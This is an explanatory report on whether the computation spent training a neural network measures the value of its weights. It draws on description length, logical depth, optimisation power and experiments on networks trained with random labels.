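# Whether training effort measures the value of trained neural network weights

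## What do training effort, description length and value mean?

Training a neural network uses computation and leaves information in the network, and either quantity looks like a natural measure of the network's value. Anyone who claims that effort measures value therefore has to say which effort and which value they mean, and in what units. To see why, suppose an engineer trains two networks of the same design on the same photographs, one with the true labels ("frog", "truck") and the other with random labels. Both will fit their training data almost perfectly, as the essay *The paper that killed deep learning theory* recounts for several network designs, but only the network trained on true labels will name the object in a new photograph better than chance.

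### Weights, training and loss

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and the weights together determine how the network responds to any input. Before training, the weights are usually random numbers, and the outputs are useless. The training program compares an output with the right answer, works out which way to move each weight to reduce the error, shifts all the weights slightly, and starts again. Each shift is called a training step and is usually based on a batch of examples.

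In a labelling task, the network outputs a probability for each possible label. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) defines as minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits. If the network gave the correct label a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.15 bits; at 0.5 it is 1 bit, at 0.1 about 3.3 bits, and at 0.01 about 6.6 bits. The training loss is the average over the training set, and the test loss is the average over fresh examples from the same source.

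A network can have a low training loss and a very high test loss. With ten classes, for example, a network might always put 99% of its probability on one class and spread the other 1% evenly over the remaining nine. If the class it picks is unrelated to the true label, it will be right one time in ten, the same as random guessing, but its test loss will be about 8.8 bits. A network that gives every class a probability of 1/10 has a test loss of 3.3 bits. Accuracy and loss can therefore rank two networks differently, because loss penalises unwarranted confidence.

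### Three kinds of effort

Training effort usually means computation, the number of arithmetic operations that training took. For language models, a common estimate is six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) processed in training. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses this rule and calculates the number of tokens by multiplying the tokens per training step by the number of steps. For example, training a model with 100 million weights for 1,000 steps of 500,000 tokens each takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, which a machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would complete in about five minutes.

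The number of training steps is different from the amount of computation, although the two often rise together. If an engineer doubles the batch size and halves the number of steps, the computation stays the same. Neither number includes the researchers' time or the earlier runs they threw away.

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes measuring optimisation in bits, as minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of possible outcomes that score at least as well as the one achieved. In the example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, reaching the second best of eight outcomes counts as two bits. This measures the result of a search, not the effort spent on it, so a lucky first guess and a year of computation get the same score if they reach equally good weights. In the comments under *Measuring Optimization Power*, a reply that appears to be Yudkowsky's own sets effort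 aside because a problem that stops one searcher may be trivial for another. A later commenter admits to having confused optimisation with effort for years. The two are easy to confuse because a very improbable set of weights looks like the product of a lot of work, so this report includes bits of optimisation among its candidate measures of effort.

### Three kinds of value

In the narrowest sense, a network's value is how well it predicts on new examples. Test loss measures this directly if the new examples come from the same source as the training examples. A network that reads one hospital's X-rays well has value in this sense even if it fails on X-rays from another hospital's scanner.

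Weights can also be useful for tasks other than the one they were trained on. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that a trained network contains circuits that carry out particular operations, and that the network can reuse these on data that looks unrelated to its training data. This value may not show up in the test loss on the original task. Finzi and colleagues also caution that even a large amount of structure in the weights may not help with a particular task.

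Ready-made weights also save their user money. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a person who downloads the published weights of such a system avoids that cost. The saving is what this user would otherwise have had to spend, which may be much less than the developer spent if a cheaper network would have been good enough.

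Sometimes trained weights save effort by making search easier. Gan and Isola (2026) examined the weights close to those of trained models and reported that large models are surrounded by many variants that are good at particular tasks, including mathematics, story-writing, programming and chemistry. These variants are so dense that random changes to the weights soon find one. Around small models, good variants are rare, and finding one takes a proper search algorithm. The effort needed to acquire a skill therefore depends heavily on the starting weights, which makes it hard to infer the finished network's value from the effort of its last stage of training.

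These values can also diverge in the other direction. A network can predict its task perfectly but save its users almost no work, because a student could retrain it in an afternoon.

### Why a loss is a length

The bits in a loss are the same unit used to measure files and messages. Suppose a sender wants to transmit labels to a receiver as a string of zeros and ones. They must first agree on a code, such as a table with one codeword for each label. If the labels are cat, dog, frog and truck, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, a good table is 0, 10, 110 and 111. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can split 0110 into 0 and 110 and read "cat, frog" without a comma. The codewords are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits long, and each length equals minus the base-2 logarithm of the label's probability.

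The match holds generally because codeword lengths are limited in much the same way as probabilities. Once the sender has given 0 to "cat", no other codeword may begin with 0, which rules out half of all possible strings. In general, a codeword of n bits uses up a share of 2⁻ⁿ. By Kraft's inequality, one of the results on codes that *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) reviews, the shares cannot add up to more than 1, and any set of lengths within this limit is achievable. Probabilities also add up to 1, so the sender can give each label a share equal to its probability, which means a codeword of −log₂ p bits. Shortening one codeword below that forces another to grow, and if the probabilities are correct, no other set of lengths gives a shorter average.

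A label with probability 1/10 calls for 3.32 bits, but a codeword must be a whole number of bits long. Coding many labels together reduces the rounding. Three labels from ten equally likely classes make 1,000 combinations, and ten bits can distinguish 1,024, so each label takes 3.33 bits. Arithmetic coding, which *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) describes step by step, codes the whole sequence of labels together. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it among the possible labels in proportion to their probabilities, keeps the part belonging to the label that actually occurred, and divides that part again for the next label. The sender then transmits one binary fraction that lies inside the last interval. A less probable sequence leaves a narrower interval, which takes more digits to specify. *Language Modeling is Monotone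 Compression* (2026) puts the overhead at no more than two bits for the whole message, however long, so one can add up the fractional lengths without rounding each one.

If the probabilities come from a neural network that both parties hold, the message length is the sum, over all examples, of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, which is again the cross-entropy loss. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) concludes that the ordinary training of a language model already minimises the length of a compressed file.

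CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images in ten equally common classes. Without a network, the sender can only treat the classes as equally likely, and needs 50,000 × log₂ 10, or about 166,100 bits (roughly 21 kilobytes), to send the labels. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, use this number as a check on every other code, because a code must exploit some relation between the photographs and their labels to beat it by any real margin. The number depends on the classes being equally common. If nine labels in ten were "cat" and the other nine classes shared the rest equally, a sender who knew these proportions could transmit 50,000 labels in about 39,300 bits without using the photographs.

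When a sender uses a trained network to compress the labels, the message length must include the bits needed to send the network, because the sender could only have made it by using the labels. Suppose instead that the receiver already has a network that gives every correct label a probability of 0.99. Each label then takes 0.0145 bits, and the whole set takes about 725. The network that memorised the lottery labels could achieve this too, an apparent saving of over 165,000 bits on labels that contain no pattern.

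### Sending the network first

The direct way to include the network in the description is a two-part code, in which the sender transmits the network and then the labels, encoded using the network's probabilities. Donoway and colleagues write the total as L(M) + L(D | M), the description length of the model plus that of the data given the model. A description length is always a number of bits under a stated code, and the sender and receiver have to agree on a code for the model just as they do for the labels. Under the minimum description length principle, a formal version of the preference for simple explanations, the best model is the one with the smallest total. A more complex model is therefore better only if it shortens the second part by more bits than it adds to the first.

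For neural networks, the first part is much larger than the second. Computers commonly store a weight as a 32-bit number, so a network with one million weights takes 32 million bits, which Blier and Ollivier put at about 200 times the number of bits needed to send the CIFAR-10 labels with no network. The file size also doesn't depend on what the network has learned, since it is the same before training, after training on true labels and after training on random ones.

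The sender can store the weights in fewer bits. Engineers who want to fit networks onto phones delete unimportant connections and round the remaining weights, but the best such result that Blier and Ollivier found for CIFAR-10 still came to more than 14 million bits for the weights alone. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that the sender also has to choose a precision for the weights, and that this choice shifts the balance between the two parts, because coarser weights take fewer bits to send but make predictions worse. All these figures are upper limits, because they come from particular codes for the weights and a much shorter code might exist.

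### Sending only the labels

The prequential code avoids the problem because the sender never transmits the weights. The name is short for "predictive sequential", and the statistician A. P. Dawid developed the idea in the 1980s. The sender and the receiver both have the photographs. Before transmission, they agree on everything else that training requires except the labels: the network's design, its initial weights, the training procedure and its settings, and the random seed, so that both make the same random choices.

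The sender shows the first photograph to the untrained network and uses the resulting probabilities to code the first label. The receiver runs an identical network on the same photograph, gets the same probabilities, and so can decode the label. Both then train on that label in exactly the same way, so their networks stay identical and become slightly better. They repeat this for each remaining label, using the updated networks each time. The length of the message is the sum of −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ) over all i, where pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the network trained on the first i − 1 labels gives to the true label yᵢ of photograph xᵢ.

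A toy case shows the saving. Let there be four labels, each either yes or no, and let the network improve quickly.

| Label | The network has trained on | Probability given to the true label | Cost in bits | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | 1/2 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | label 1 | 3/4 | 0.415 | 1.415 |
| 3 | labels 1 and 2 | 7/8 | 0.193 | 1.608 |
| 4 | labels 1 to 3 | 15/16 | 0.093 | 1.701 |

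Four yes-or-no labels take 4 bits to send without a network and about 1.7 bits with this one. A real message has a whole number of bits, but arithmetic coding comes close. If the true label always takes the lower part of the interval, the last interval runs from 0 to about 0.308. The binary digits 00 stand for everything from 0 to 0.25, which lies inside that interval, so a 2-bit message is enough. The saving depends on the network being right. If the fourth label had been the one to which the network gave a probability of only 1/16, that label alone would have taken 4 bits and the total would have been 5.6, more than without a network.

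Once the receiver has decoded the last label, both parties hold the full training set and can train the final network for as many further passes as they like without sending more bits. Yang and colleagues observe that the receiver ends up with the weights even though the message encodes only labels.

Training afresh after each of 50,000 labels would take far too long, so in practice the two parties work in blocks. Blier and Ollivier sent the first few labels with the code that treats all classes as equally likely, trained a network on them, used it to encode the next block, and then retrained on everything sent so far. With their best network, which reached 93% accuracy on test images, the CIFAR-10 labels took 45,300 bits, or 27% of the reference figure. Donoway and colleagues use a version that needs less computation, in which the network is never reset and takes a training step after each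 batch. The code length is then the sum of the losses during the first pass through the data, each recorded before the network trains on that batch. An engineer can calculate it from an ordinary training log.

The resulting code length depends on how quickly a network learns as well as how well it ends up performing. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) relates it to the area under the learning curve, the plot of performance against the number of examples seen. A slow start lengthens the code. After 1,000 images, Blier and Ollivier's best network needed fewer bits per label than blind guessing, but it had used so many bits on earlier labels that its total did not fall below that of guessing until about 5,000 images. The order of the examples also affects the code length, so Donoway and colleagues advise anyone comparing two code lengths to keep the order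 fixed or average over several orders.

To decode the short message, the receiver has to repeat all the training. The two-part code gives the receiver a far longer message, but the network can be used at once. Finzi and colleagues give an extreme example of this difference in AlphaZero, a game-playing system. It learned without human examples, using only the rules of a game and a training algorithm, both simple to describe. A very short message containing these and the random seed would in principle let a receiver regenerate the weights. Yet the weights themselves are large, the network plays at a superhuman level, and anyone who has the weights can skip the computation that produced them.

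## Why might training effort be expected to measure value?

In 1988 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed that the value of a message is the work its sender plausibly did and its receiver no longer has to do. AlphaZero's weights offer this kind of saving. Bennett's example was an ephemeris, a table of the positions of the moon and planets for every day of a century. Anyone with the equations of motion and a set of starting positions could calculate the table, so in one sense it contains nothing new, but it saves its owner a great deal of calculation. A record of coin tosses contains more information, since no formula could replace it, but it saves nobody any work.

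Trained weights look like an ephemeris because the recipe for them is short and the calculation is long. If their value lies in the calculation that the user skips, then training effort seems to be the right measure, and a developer who has used ten times as much computation has more valuable weights to offer. Bennett had wider hopes for the idea. A quarter of a century later, in *Computation and Civilization* (2013), he asked an audience of supercomputer users whether the theory of computation could supply a standard of ethical or cultural value independent of a human point of view. *On the Computational Complexity of Determining Value* (2021) goes further and adopts Bennett's measure as the formal definition of an object's value.

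### Logical depth

Bennett calls the measure logical depth. Many programs can make a standard computer print a given string of bits. If shorter descriptions are better explanations, the shortest of these programs is the most plausible account of how the string arose, and its running time is the best estimate of the work that went into producing it.

A string is deep only if every short program that produces it is slow. *On the Computational Complexity of Determining Value* gives an example from Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid switch on and off according to simple rules. A simple starting pattern may take an enormous number of steps to grow into something intricate, which makes the final pattern look valuable. But if a slightly more complicated starting pattern leads to the same result quickly, most of those steps were avoidable, and the slow route does not make the final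 pattern deep.

To make this exact, Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, imagines a monkey typing random bits into the computer as a program. Let P(x) be the probability that the computer prints x and stops, and Pₜ(x) the probability that it does so within t steps. A program of n bits contributes 2⁻ⁿ to these probabilities, so short programs count for much more than long ones. The string x is t-deep with b bits of confidence if

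Pₜ(x) / P(x) < 2⁻ᵇ.

With b = 20, programs that finish within t steps make up less than a millionth of the total. Bennett's 2012 post *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* states the condition in terms of length. Every program that produces the string in less than the stated time must be longer than necessary by a stated number of bits. Bennett regards those extra bits as ad hoc assumptions that one would have to accept to believe the string had a short history.

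A million zeros are shallow, because a short loop prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because no program for them is much shorter than the string, and a program that contains the string and prints it is fast. The second million digits of pi look just as random, but a short program can calculate them by working through the first million and discarding those. The second million may be deep, although nobody has proved it.

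Bennett also proved that a fast process has only a low probability of turning a shallow object into a deep one, which he calls the slow growth law. This is probably the best argument for treating effort as a sign of value. If a network's weights are deep, and the data and starting weights were not, then training must have taken a lot of computation, however clever the engineers were.

The law doesn't work in reverse, because a long computation can produce a shallow result. Bennett's example is old rocks, which contain isotopic evidence of their age but are not deep if a computer could simulate their ageing quickly. Similarly, if an engineer runs training for another thousand passes after the weights have stopped changing, the extra passes add no depth.

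### How deep are the two networks?

Logical depth is a property of strings, so applying it to a neural network requires choosing a string, and the answer depends on that choice. The comparison below is reasoning from Bennett's definition, not a published result.

Suppose an engineer has trained a network with a million weights on the CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels, and a second engineer, who already has the photographs, wants to reproduce the exact weights. A program could list them quickly, but it would take 32 million bits. A program that contains the labels, the training procedure and the random seed takes little more than 166,100 bits but has to repeat the training. The fast program is almost 32 million bits longer, so unless someone finds a shortcut, the weights are deep relative to the photographs. The same is true of a network trained on the true labels. The two networks are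 therefore about equally deep by this measure, although only the one trained on the true labels can recognise what a photograph shows.

The result also depends on computers generating the initial weights from a short seed. If the first engineer had set them by tossing coins, a program that repeated the training would have to include every toss, making it about as long as the list. Most of the depth could then disappear, though users of the network would notice no difference.

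The network's behaviour on the training set is the string of 50,000 labels it gives to the photographs. A lookup table reproduces this string at once, in 166,100 bits. Random labels almost certainly have no description much shorter than the table, so they are almost certainly shallow, as coin tosses are. For the true labels, the table is just as fast but longer than necessary, because Blier and Ollivier's prequential code needed only 45,300 bits. The table's extra 120,800 bits or so are what Bennett would call ad hoc assumptions, and avoiding them requires slow training. The true labels may therefore be deep relative to the photographs, although somebody might find a program that is both short and fast. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* states that nobody can prove an object shallow, and that proving one deep takes exponential effort.

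So logical depth, unlike the amount of computation, can distinguish the two networks, provided that we measure the depth of the labels rather than the weights. But the depth of the true labels comes from their relation to the photographs, and that relation existed before anyone trained a network.

A third candidate is the network's behaviour on photographs from outside the training set. The network trained on random labels will label these too, and the table of training labels does not help predict its output. Anyone who wanted those outputs would need the weights or would have to repeat the training, so the weights do save work, but nobody has a reason to do that work. Bennett's account of value seems to need an extra condition, that the receiver would otherwise have wanted the work done. Logical depth does not include this condition.

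Szabo (1994) makes a similar complaint in *Measuring Complexity*. He argues that depth measures cost, though it sometimes goes together with value, and that calling something valuable because it was expensive repeats the mistake of Marx's labour theory of value. The last California condor would cost far more to replace than the billionth cow, but the cow is more useful to someone who needs a meal or a jacket. Szabo thinks people tend to confuse cost with value because a part that took a lot of design or computation for one purpose is more likely than most to be useful for another.

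In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, Bennett calls an object "wise" if it is deep and also makes a large and interesting family of other deep objects quick to compute. A pretrained model from which engineers can develop many skills with little extra computation fits this description fairly well. A buyer would pay for wisdom rather than depth alone, and the weights of a network trained on random labels could be deep without being wise.

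### Counting the optimisation in bits

As a formula, Yudkowsky's measure gives a process that reaches outcome x an optimisation power of

OP(x) = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as x / number of all possible outcomes).

If some outcomes are more likely than others to begin with, the fraction becomes the probability of doing at least as well as x without optimisation. *How to measure optimisation power* counts a one-in-a-million solution as 19.9 bits. Each further bit halves the share of outcomes that are good enough.

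Somebody might use this to value a network because almost all settings of the weights are useless, so finding one that works is improbable. *Measuring Optimization Power* also extends the idea from outcomes that people want for their own sake to tools. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which counts as an optimised object because it serves its owner's purposes, even though the owner attaches little value to the car for its own sake. A trained network is a tool in the same sense.

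The measure also seems to rise with effort. Someone guessing at random needs about 2ⁿ tries to reach an n-bit outcome. *What does Optimization Mean, Again?* (Davidmanheim, 2019) quotes a description of optimisation in which "n bits" just means sampling 2ⁿ points and keeping the best. In such a search, rarer outcomes take more effort, so if rarer outcomes are also better, effort, bits and value all rise together.

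The two networks provide a test. Let the possible outcomes be all the ways of labelling the 50,000 training photographs with ten classes, and let the objective be to match as many of the training labels as possible. Only one of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ labellings matches every label, so a network that produces it scores log₂ 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 166,100 bits. This is also the length of the labels under a code that ignores the photographs. A network that gets half of the labels right scores nearly 37,000 bits. These figures are the same whether the labels are true or random, because the calculation takes the objective as given and doesn't assess whether it is worth achieving.

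One could choose a better objective, such as matching the true labels of CIFAR-10's 10,000 separate test photographs. A network that labels 93% of them correctly, as Blier and Ollivier's best network did, scores about 27,300 bits. A network trained on random labels gets about one in ten right and scores about 1 bit. The measure now separates the two networks, but only because the objective is test accuracy. The 27,300 bits are test accuracy in different units, so calculating them requires already knowing how well the network performs.

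The number of bits also doesn't track training effort. Reaching 166,100 bits by random guessing would take about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ tries, more than any computer could ever make, but gradient descent, the usual training method, gets there in an ordinary run. In the comments under Davidmanheim's post, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski defends Yudkowsky's definition as a measure of power but rejects the idea that inspired it, that optimisation is random search.

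### Counting how far the weights have narrowed

Charlie Steiner, another commenter under Davidmanheim's post, proposed a measure that applies directly to neural networks. Before training, an engineer draws the weights at random from a broad distribution. If the engineer repeats the training from many different draws, the final weights will follow a narrower distribution. Steiner suggested that the amount of narrowing is a good measure of how much the network has been optimised.

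The width of a distribution in bits is usually measured by its entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify one draw from it. If each weight can initially take any of 256 equally likely values, its entropy is 8 bits. If training leaves only 16 equally likely values, its entropy falls to 4 bits. When a million weights narrow independently in this way, the network has undergone 4 million bits of optimisation. The proposal is attractive because it only requires comparing the weights before and after training, without specifying an objective or deciding which outcomes are better.

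Without an objective, however, any kind of narrowing counts. Steiner asked for a case in which the distribution narrows a lot with little optimisation. A program that sets every weight to zero is one such case. It narrows the distribution to a single point, so it would get the highest possible score, yet it is one line long, runs in an instant and leaves a worthless network that gives the same output for every photograph.

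Rescaling causes a subtler problem. In many networks, an engineer can halve all the weights going into a layer and double all those coming out without changing the network's outputs. Halving a weight removes one bit of entropy and doubling it adds one. If 900,000 weights go in and 100,000 come out, this rescaling narrows the distribution by 800,000 bits.

Davidmanheim replied to Steiner that entropy does not allow straightforward comparison of different types of optimisation, since the entropy of a distribution over weights is not the same kind of quantity as Yudkowsky's count of outcomes. He added that gradient descent can fail badly, and that a lucky starting point can make it converge unreasonably fast, so a measure has to account for both the algorithm and the space it searches. He said he needed to understand the matter better, and Demski said much the same. The proposal was a question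 in a comment thread, and nobody there developed it into a theory. Training on random labels would also get credit under it, because those labels too push the weights away from their starting point and towards settings that fit.

### Where the counting starts

*How to measure optimisation power* asks what exactly counts as a random try. The answer affects how many bits an outcome is worth. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the same taco is worth more bits in the desert. Choosing a default distribution to suit the place can account for this, but the commenter argues that finding the correct default is then the whole problem, because anyone who knows it already knows which tasks are hard.

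For neural networks, the equivalent of Berkeley is a good set of starting weights. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured how much the starting weights matter. They took a trained model, added a small random number to every weight, tested the altered model on a task and repeated this many times. They define the solution density as the probability that such a change improves the model's score by at least a given margin:

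δ(m) = P[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ],

where θ stands for the original weights, ε for the random change, s for the score and m for the margin. Minus the base-2 logarithm of this density is Yudkowsky's measure, with small random changes to the existing weights as the default. If half of all changes are good enough, finding one is worth 1 bit.

Gan and Isola measured the density of helpful random changes around Qwen2.5 language models ranging from half a billion to 32 billion weights. The density rose steadily with size, from a negligible share around the small models. On some tasks most of the random changes helped, so finding an improvement took less than 1 bit of optimisation. The margin is measured from each model's own starting score, so a five-point gain does not bring a large model and a small one to the same level. Still, the experiment shows that the number of bits of optimisation a skill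 requires depends on where the search begins.

They then used random guessing as a training method. In one experiment they made 3,000 random changes to a model, kept the 50 versions that did best on a number puzzle called Countdown, and combined those versions' answers to new puzzles by vote. This selects one version in 60, or about 6 bits, whatever the model, but the benefit varied greatly between models. Starting from untrained weights, the method scored close to zero at every size. It did not help a pretrained model with 0.1 billion weights and helped one with 0.5 billion only a little, but accuracy rose quickly from about 1.5 billion weights upwards. At the largest sizes the advantage over the unaltered model shrank again, because that model was already doing well.

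A smaller experiment shows the same pattern without language models. Gan and Isola trained a simple network to continue curves, then tried 1,000 random changes to its weights to see whether any would make it continue a particular straight line well. In an untrained network, the changes made almost no difference to the output, and none made it continue the line well. In a network trained on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, the changes produced many different continuations, and some fitted the line well. A network trained only on straight lines was already nearly perfect, so the changes could not improve it.

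The scores overstate some of the language models' improvement. On a set of school mathematics problems, one model reached 86.7% accuracy by random guessing and voting. Gan and Isola traced 19.0 percentage points of that to questions the original model had solved but answered in a format the marking program rejected, and another 12.3 points to questions it had got wrong. They measure value by the benchmark score, which rises whether a model learns arithmetic or learns where to put the answer.

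### Bits put in and bits got out

So far the bits have measured how improbable the weights are, or how improbable their performance is on a fixed set of photographs. A trained model can also cause otherwise improbable events in the world, and Yudkowsky's formula applies to those too. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he observes that the programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, had to optimise it only once, although the machine had to optimise each game separately.

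Suppose a chess program always finds the best of 32 legal moves. It exerts 5 bits of optimisation per move, or 200 bits in a 40-move game. After a million games it has exerted 200 million bits, without the programmers changing it since the first game. This total has no fixed relation to the bits that went into the program, because it depends on how often people use the program and for what. A network that has memorised random labels may have taken as many bits to produce, but it exerts none when labelling new photographs, because it does no better than chance.

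Bits of the second kind are closer to what people mean by a network's value, but a training log isn't enough to measure them. Someone has to run the model on the task and compare the results with what would have happened otherwise.

### When more effort does bring more value

A longer training run will still usually produce a better network than a shorter one, up to a point, if the data contain something useful and the engineer keeps the data, the network design and the method the same. Gan and Isola's random guessing is a clean example because only the number of guesses changes. On Countdown, with a model of 3 billion weights, accuracy rose with the number of guesses, provided that they kept only a small enough share of the altered models. The gains flattened at large numbers of guesses, even when plotted against the logarithm of the effort.

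More training can also make a network worse on new examples even as it improves on the training set, so engineers often stop a run early. In a comment under Davidmanheim's post, John Maxwell guessed that this decline happens because a long enough search ends up on a tall, narrow peak, a solution that scores very well on the training objective but generalises poorly.

Computation can even be a fair guide across different methods if the starting point is good enough. When Gan and Isola gave random guessing and three standard methods the same amount of computation to improve pretrained language models, guessing, helped by its 50-way vote, mostly matched or beat the others. They conclude that the choice of method matters little once good solutions are dense around the starting weights. It matters a great deal when starting from untrained weights, because random guessing fails there while gradient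 descent can produce a working model. Davidmanheim makes the general point that a long search may only mean that the searcher is inefficient.

Differences in training method can be large enough that a model trained with less computation outperforms one trained with more. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computation used to train AI systems, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier. GPT-5 still did better on standard tests of mathematics and programming. OpenAI has not published the computation for either model, so the comparison depends on Epoch's estimates. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 mainly to predict text, on a very large scale, whereas it also trained GPT-5 to work through a problem at length before answering.

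## What does it take to train a network on random labels?

GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 differ in training method as well as in computation, so comparing them cannot show whether effort measures value when the method stays the same. A better test would compare two networks that differ only in what there was to learn. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained such pairs in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, using standard networks and photographs. For one network in each pair, they gave every training photograph a random label and kept the usual training program and settings. They wanted to test theories of why networks do well on new examples, but they also recorded how long training took, so their results bear on effort too.

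### The experiment

The CIFAR-10 experiments used five networks. Three were reduced versions of AlexNet and Inception, image-recognition designs from the 2010s that slide small pattern detectors across the picture. Inception was used both with and without batch normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside a network to steady its training. The other two were multilayer perceptrons, a simpler design in which every unit passes its output to every unit in the next layer. The table gives each network's accuracy in percent when trained without the usual safeguards against memorisation.

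| Network | Weights | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
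| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

All five networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly but performed at chance on new photographs. No one could tell from training accuracy alone which of the two Inception networks had learned to recognise a frog.

Random labels took somewhat longer to fit than true labels. The training loss was slow to start falling because the corrections for different photographs initially had nothing in common, but then it fell quickly. Zhang and colleagues describe the increase in training time as a small constant factor, which they plot but don't state as a number in the text. In *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, LessWrong writer LawrenceC says random labels took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as true labels. That range was probably read off the plot, so it is best treated as approximate.

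Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, using a full-sized Inception network. With random labels, the network reached 95.20% accuracy on the training set and 0.11% on new photographs, where chance is 0.1%. With true labels, it reached 99.53% and 59.80%. The network fit the random labels slightly less well, but the researchers had not adjusted any settings for them and thought that some adjustment would probably remove the difference.

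In three other experiments, they corrupted the photographs instead of the labels. They rearranged the pixels of every photograph in the same way, rearranged each photograph's pixels differently, or replaced the pixels with Gaussian noise, random numbers with the same average and spread as the originals. The networks still fitted the training set. With individually scrambled pixels or pure noise, the networks began to fit sooner than with random labels on real photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because two images of noise resemble each other less than two photographs of cats do, which makes it easier to give them different labels.

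When they randomised only some of the labels, training effort and the value of the weights moved in opposite directions. The networks fitted the whole training set whatever the share of random labels, but as that share rose, training took longer and accuracy on new photographs fell steadily towards 10%.

### How a network can fit noise

It may seem odd that a network can fit labels that follow no rule. Zhang and colleagues prove that a small one can do it, with 2n + d weights for n examples that each consist of d numbers. Their network computes

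c(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ max(⟨a, x⟩ − bⱼ, 0).

Here a is a list of d weights, one per pixel value. The network multiplies each pixel value of a photograph x by its weight and adds up the results to get a single number, ⟨a, x⟩. If no two photographs are identical, one can choose a so that no two get the same number. The network has n units, one for each photograph. Unit j outputs the amount by which ⟨a, x⟩ exceeds a threshold bⱼ, or zero if ⟨a, x⟩ is below bⱼ. The network multiplies each unit's output by a weight wⱼ and adds up the results to give the label. In total, it has d weights in a, n thresholds and n output weights.

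The trick is to put one threshold just below each photograph's number, so that the photograph with the lowest number activates only one unit, the next activates two, and so on. One can then set the output weights in order, each correcting the total for one more photograph without changing the totals for the earlier ones.

Suppose three photographs have the numbers 1, 2 and 3 and the arbitrary labels 1, 0 and 1, and let the thresholds be 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The first photograph's number exceeds the first threshold by 0.5, so w₁ must be 2 to give the label 1. For the second photograph, the first unit contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3, so w₂ must be −6 to bring the total to 0. For the third, the first two units contribute 5 − 9 = −4, so w₃ must be 10 to bring the total to 1. All three labels are now correct, but a new photograph with the number 2.5 would get −2, which is neither 0 nor 1.

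Zhang and colleagues cropped the CIFAR-10 images to 28 × 28 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so each image consists of 2,352 numbers. The construction needs 102,352 weights for 50,000 of these images, and even the smallest network in the table has almost twelve times as many. Setting the weights this way takes about 4 billion operations, roughly a hundredth of what that smallest network needs for one training pass through the images.

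The proof shows only that suitable weights exist. The experiments were needed to show that gradient descent, which starts from random weights and makes small corrections, finds such weights.

### How the course of learning differs

If networks can memorise noise this easily, perhaps they memorise real photographs too and do well on new ones for some other reason. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) looked for differences in how networks learn noise and real data, using CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

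In one experiment they trained a perceptron for a single pass and recorded which examples it got wrong, then repeated this from 100 different starting points. With real data, many examples were almost always right or almost always wrong after one pass, as one would expect if the network first picks up a few common patterns that suit some digits and not others. When they replaced the images with noise, all examples were about equally hard, and the remaining differences were no larger than chance would produce. Random labels on real images gave an intermediate result, which suggests that the network still uses patterns that the images share. (Whether those patterns are good for anything is a separate matter.)

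They also measured how strongly each training example affected the network's later loss. Only a small share of the examples had a large effect when the data was real, but nearly all did when it was random. This fits the idea that a network has to store random examples one by one, but can mostly fit a typical real example using what it has learned from others.

By the same reasoning, training effort should grow faster with dataset size when a network is memorising random data than when it is learning from real data. The network has to store each new random example separately, whereas a new photograph of a cat mostly repeats what it has learned from earlier ones. Arpit and colleagues found this pattern when they replaced some of the images with noise and measured the number of passes needed to reach 100% training accuracy. The "small constant factor" may therefore not stay constant as datasets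 grow, although this test used random images, not random labels.

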